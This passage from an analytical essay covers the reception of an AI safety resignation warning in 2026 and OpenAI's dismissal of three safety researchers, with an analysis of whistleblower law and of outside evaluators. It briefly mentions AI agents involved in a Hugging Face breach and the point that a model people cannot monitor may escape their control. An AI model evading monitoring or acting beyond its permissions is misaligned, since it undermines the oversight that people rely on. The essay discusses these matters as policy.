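| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI's release method and the Hugging Face breach | None made public | OpenAI's disclosure of the breach | Safeguards like those at nuclear plants | None known |

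Coxon's warning involved the clearest personal sacrifice and drew the strongest public support from colleagues, but it was less specific than Benton's or Robinson's. The table can't show which feature made a warning effective, because it covers only six cases, from different political circumstances. A regulator could also have begun a confidential inquiry after any of the warnings.

### Why Coxon reached so many people

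Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that more senior people had issued similar warnings before. Leike's thread received 6.1 million views. Forlini reported over 150 million for Coxon's post, about 25 times as many. View counts don't measure how many people read and believed a post, but they still show that Coxon's received far more attention.

Lichtenberg attributed part of the difference to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of respondents thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. In the first quarter of the year, local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion.

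People who are angry about electricity bills don't necessarily fear extinction, so their anger explains only why they might be receptive to bad news about AI companies. The summer's break-ins are a more direct explanation. Coxon could point to events that had already happened, while Leike and Sharma had asked readers to imagine them. Industry leaders had also just made the subject newsworthy. In the days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had written that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" once people understand the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

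Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, a concept from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when they encounter it often, and they then repeat it, exposing others to it. The claim can therefore spread without new evidence. This process can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

A related idea, the information cascade, shows why a crowd's agreement can be weak evidence even if everyone in it is sensible. In this invented example, a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has some private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time:

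1. The first person follows their evidence and publicly says that the warning is true.
2. The second person's evidence points the same way, so they say so too. If it had pointed the other way, they would have had one piece of evidence on each side, and we can assume they would have trusted their own.
3. The third person's evidence suggests that the warning is false. But they can infer that two other people had evidence that it was true, so they sensibly conclude that there is still a 70% chance that it is true, and agree with them.
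4. Everyone after that faces the same calculation and agrees as well, whatever their own evidence shows.

If the warning is false, there is a 9% chance (30% × 30%) that the first two people are both mistaken and start a false alarm. People who agree after them add no further evidence, however many there are.

A cascade could therefore explain why millions of people shared Coxon's post, but not why Hubinger agreed with it. Benton wrote that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, and more than 1,000 AI employees had signed the July letter before Coxon said anything. They didn't form their views during a few days of excitement on X, though they may have influenced each other over the years.

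Timing and cascades probably combined to spread Coxon's warning. A frightening event makes people more willing to share a warning, and once enough of them share it, it reaches many others. Neither explanation depends much on what Coxon knew, so the size of his audience isn't evidence that his warning was more accurate than Sharma's.

### From attention to action

American politicians responded within two days. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of being in a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Don Beyer called for swift and broad regulation. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a way to shut down dangerous AI. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged to brief other senators the following week and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lichtenberg reported that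 a former UK Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

Most of these politicians already favoured stricter rules, and Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned. Senator Ted Cruz's reply is better evidence that the warning had an effect, because he had been one of Washington's loudest advocates for beating China in AI. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. But a senator risks much less by agreeing that a danger exists than by voting for a particular restriction.

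Some public bodies noted the resignation but took no action. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is an entry in an international database of AI incidents and hazards, with an AI-generated summary and a notice that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

Action on AI safety had also begun before Coxon's posts, so Coxon cannot be credited with everything that happened afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work after the summer's break-ins, and members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

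On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate. METR says it covers the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to anticipate them better. Because of the incident, senators could ask what the agents had done, which safeguards had failed and whether the company had reported it. Coxon's posts may have made them more interested in the answers.

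The case shows that general warnings can achieve something. Coxon's posts led Hubinger to say publicly that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, and Benton to publish specific proposals for disclosure. They also gave politicians an occasion to promote measures they already supported. But these colleagues were willing to speak openly, and the public already knew about several real incidents. Sharma's letter came before those incidents, and his colleagues didn't publicly fill in the details.

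By early December, Congress had passed none of the major proposals for regulating advanced AI. Coxon's warning might still help one pass, but the proposal's sponsors would have to decide questions he had left open, such as which models to restrict, who would inspect them and when a company could resume training.

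## Dismissals of OpenAI safety staff in 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. They replied that they had acted within the scope of their jobs and the company's usual practices.

Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Both also worked on monitorability, meaning how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

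### The two accounts

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three dismissed researchers of handling information "outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later, the company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

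OpenAI said in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The researchers published their account on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe three different situations.

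Korbak dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation, and the letter says he made every effort to follow them as they stood. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no examples and put nothing in writing.

Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable, which required a lot of contact with people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

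Wang had access to an executive's email because she had once needed it for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access, but it didn't, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. The letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Both sides could be partly right. Staff often work by habits looser than the written rules, so someone can follow normal practice and still violate a policy. The letter includes a related complaint that conduct OpenAI considered normal a month earlier may now be grounds for dismissal.

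### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

OpenAI says the researchers violated its policies and mishandled information, but it hasn't publicly identified the policies, the information, the people who received it or any resulting harm. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. That conflicts with the reason Korbak says he heard.

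The researchers deny being the source for The Information's 1 September article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They also mention a rumour that they shared a board-level memo, and say that OpenAI never raised it with them. OpenAI hasn't publicly accused them of either leak.

METR might be able to say whether Korbak told it anything unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. The researchers haven't published the messages and documents at issue, and doing so might reveal confidential information.

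If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI refused to tell him privately, in writing, what he had done wrong. Employers have ordinary reasons to say little publicly about a dismissal, because a detailed accusation could expose them to a defamation claim, and explaining what an employee leaked can repeat the leak. Those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would refuse to tell Korbak himself.

### What happened by December

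Critics focused on the timing. On 12 September Sam Altman had endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. About two weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that the dismissals came two days after the signing. The three, who include advocates for AI whistleblowers, wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. That claim goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI says there were other violations and nobody has published the investigation.

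Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that 20 House Democrats had sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. They also asked the company to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight existed. Such a letter puts political pressure on a company but, unlike a subpoena, doesn't oblige it to produce documents.

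The researchers had addressed their own letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is a committee of the board, and to its Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. It is unclear whether dismissing safety researchers counts as such a decision. None of the three bodies is known to have replied publicly.

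The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 16 November, it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

However, the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access" and may tell the public about the limits on its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access.

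In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the dismissals to justify the limits. It may simply have wanted to start small.

By early December, no lawsuit or official complaint by the three researchers was publicly known. That is weak evidence about whether they have a case, because employees in California have a year to file a retaliation complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner, and complaints to agencies can be confidential.

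### How an employee proves retaliation

In most American whistleblower cases, the employee has to prove four things, and the employer then gets a chance to defend itself:

1. The employee made a protected disclosure.
2. The employer knew about the disclosure or suspected it.
3. The employer took adverse action, such as a dismissal or a pay cut.
4. The disclosure contributed to that action.
5. The employer can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure.

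The disclosure doesn't have to be the main reason for the dismissal. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint company fired a salesman who said his supervisor told him to tint unpopular paint the wrong colour so the company wouldn't have to buy it back from a store. The company said it fired him for poor performance. The California Supreme Court held that employees suing under section 1102.5 don't have to show that the employer's stated reason was false, because a true reason and an illegal one can both contribute to a dismissal.

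Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", meaning that OpenAI's stated reason was a cover for the real one. In a California whistleblower case, he would have to prove that he had made a protected disclosure, but not that the stated reason was a pretext.

The employer's defence usually depends on how it has treated other staff who did the same thing. Suppose a company fires a researcher who reported a skipped safety test and had also sent confidential files to a personal email account. If the company has fired everyone else it caught sending files home, it will probably win. If it only warned five colleagues for doing so, a judge or jury would have good reason to think that the report was why it fired the researcher.

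### Applying the test to the October dismissals

The first step is the hardest for the researchers. Assuming they worked in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, they were probably covered employees under SB 53, because their jobs involved assessing and managing serious risks. They would still need to identify a report they made about a violation of law or a catastrophic danger, to someone who qualifies under the law to receive it. Their letter describes safety work and open disagreement but doesn't mention such a report.

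Balesni comes closest on the public facts. He discussed monitorability with board members and executives, some of whom may have had authority over him or the power to act on a problem. A model that people can't monitor may more easily escape their control, which is one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53. But urging the industry to make a commitment is different from telling an executive that a particular OpenAI model poses a specific and substantial danger, and it is unknown whether he or the others ever did that.

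OpenAI clearly knew that Korbak was talking to METR, because that was his job. Balesni's account implies that senior people knew about his outside contacts too. If any of the three also made a protected report, it is unknown whether the people who decided to dismiss them knew about it.

Adverse action is easy to establish, since OpenAI fired them.

Korbak says OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal. If a court believes him, that is unusually direct evidence on the fourth step. But American law probably doesn't protect that communication. To connect the dismissal to a different report that is protected, he would need other evidence, such as emails between the managers who made the decision.

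Timing could help all three. California law presumes that certain punishments are retaliation if they come within 90 days of protected activity, though the employer can rebut this. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, 72 days before news of the dismissals broke, so a protected report arising from the investigation would almost certainly fall within that period.

To defend itself, OpenAI would have to produce evidence it hasn't published: the policies, records of what each person did, and examples of how it had treated similar conduct. Under SB 53 and section 1102.5, that evidence must be clear and convincing. This would be easier if OpenAI could show that it began investigating before any protected report. It would be harder to prove that Korbak violated a clear rule if the company was writing the rules during the investigation, as stated in the letter.

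Wang's case would depend on other details. Many employers would treat reading an executive's email as serious misconduct, whatever the reader's views on AI safety. They would be less likely to fire someone who had asked for their access to be removed, opened a message by mistake and reported it immediately. IT records could show which description fits Wang.

### Are outside evaluators protected recipients?

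Employees have a clear right to report some problems to regulators, and often to managers. Most whistleblower laws don't mention private evaluators like METR, so whether a law covers reports to them depends on how it describes the people who can receive a report.

| Law | Would a report to an outside evaluator count? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Probably not; an evaluator isn't a public authority, the employee's manager or a covered colleague |
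| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Probably not, for similar reasons |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Probably not; the recipient must be a supervisor or a public body |
| Dodd-Frank Act | No; the employee must report to the SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Possibly, if the evaluator is "working for the employer" and can investigate misconduct; the law covers fraud at listed companies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if the company has appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel and the report concerns a breach the directive covers |
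| UK Employment Rights Act | Possibly, if the employee follows a procedure that the employer has authorised for reporting to that evaluator |

No publicly known ruling applies any of these laws to an AI evaluator. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the evaluator's independence could count against the employee, because an organisation that insists it doesn't work for the company fits the act's wording poorly. European and British law avoid this problem because their test is whether the employer set up or approved the reporting route.

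Korbak might argue that METR was acting for OpenAI when it investigated the breach, so telling METR something was like telling the company. But METR's role was to give an independent view, and it published its own report. The argument would also fail if he wasn't reporting a violation or a danger. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets doesn't help him either, since it covers only reports made in confidence to officials and lawyers.

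Legislators could solve this by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for something similar in 2024. The law would have to set their security standards, or companies could reasonably object to any employee sharing secrets with the evaluators.

### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute earlier in the year. In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed a vice-president responsible for product policy in January, after the executive opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sex discrimination against a male colleague. The executive called the allegation false, and OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to any issue the executive had raised at work.

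Senior managers are permitted recipients of disclosures under section 1102.5, and the company presumably knew about the executive's objection. But in California, an objection to a lawful product isn't a protected disclosure unless the product could cause a catastrophe. The objection could have qualified if the executive had reasonable cause to believe that adult mode would break a law, such as one that protects children. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the executive over the discrimination complaint anyway.

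The public evidence doesn't settle whether the discrimination happened or whether the objection played any part in the dismissal. Timing alone is weak evidence because senior staff at an AI company often argue about products, so almost any dismissal will follow a disagreement.

### Protecting secrets without frightening staff

OpenAI has a real interest in controlling what its staff tell outsiders. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from its competitor Anthropic, explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions, which works only if staff and evaluators both respect the limits on what they can disclose.

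The risk of casual leaks is also higher in a small field where people know each other and change jobs often. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Apollo is now one of OpenAI's evaluators. METR examines both OpenAI and Anthropic. These connections don't suggest that anyone behaved improperly, but a company would be careless to ignore them.

An evaluator who hears only what managers approve in advance may miss the most important problems. Staff know which logs are incomplete and which test results surprised people, and an outsider often won't know to ask about them. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, which would be very difficult without candid conversations with employees. SEC rules forbid directors and officers of listed companies to mislead financial auditors, but AI evaluators have no equivalent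 legal protection.

Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If so, a dismissal over contact with an evaluator deserves more scrutiny than an ordinary personnel dispute, because such contact is one of the few ways information leaves the company.

OpenAI could reduce the harm to its staff's confidence without revealing anything about the three researchers. It could publish what employees may tell an evaluator, who can approve exceptions, and what happens to someone who makes an honest mistake. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules. The protocols for OpenAI's November pilot include a section on discussions with employees, so the company has at least begun to formalise these rules.

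### Why colleagues might say less

A dismissal affects people who know almost nothing about it. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI is deciding whether to tell METR about a worrying test result. If OpenAI fired Korbak for sending a secret document, the engineer can avoid the same mistake by sending no documents. If it fired him for being too frank, the engineer should avoid METR altogether. OpenAI hasn't said which it was, so a cautious engineer will avoid METR.

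OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for mishandling information, so the obvious way for their colleagues to protect themselves is to share less information. Someone who still wants to warn the public has one more reason to resign and write only in general terms.

Wang described the message to remaining staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". In their letter, the researchers say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They are well placed to hear this, but they have a stake in the dispute and don't say how many people told them. No independent survey of OpenAI's staff after the dismissals is publicly known.

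Older evidence makes the fear plausible. Many of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, and some of the AI employees interviewed by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, worried about the personal consequences of reporting. Neither study measured what happens after employees see a colleague dismissed.

Some evidence points the other way. David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture appeared in *The Atlantic* within days of the news, although he had already resigned and so had less to fear. The three researchers responded with a detailed letter, but they had also lost their jobs by then, so their behaviour can't show how current OpenAI employees will act.

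Better evidence of whether the dismissals frightened staff would be easy to collect. OpenAI could publish how many concerns staff raised through its hotline before and after October, and the evaluators in its pilot could report how many employees agreed to speak to them and whether a manager was present. A fall in either number wouldn't prove that the dismissals had frightened staff, since there may also have been fewer problems to report, but it would give the company's directors a reason to ask whether they had.
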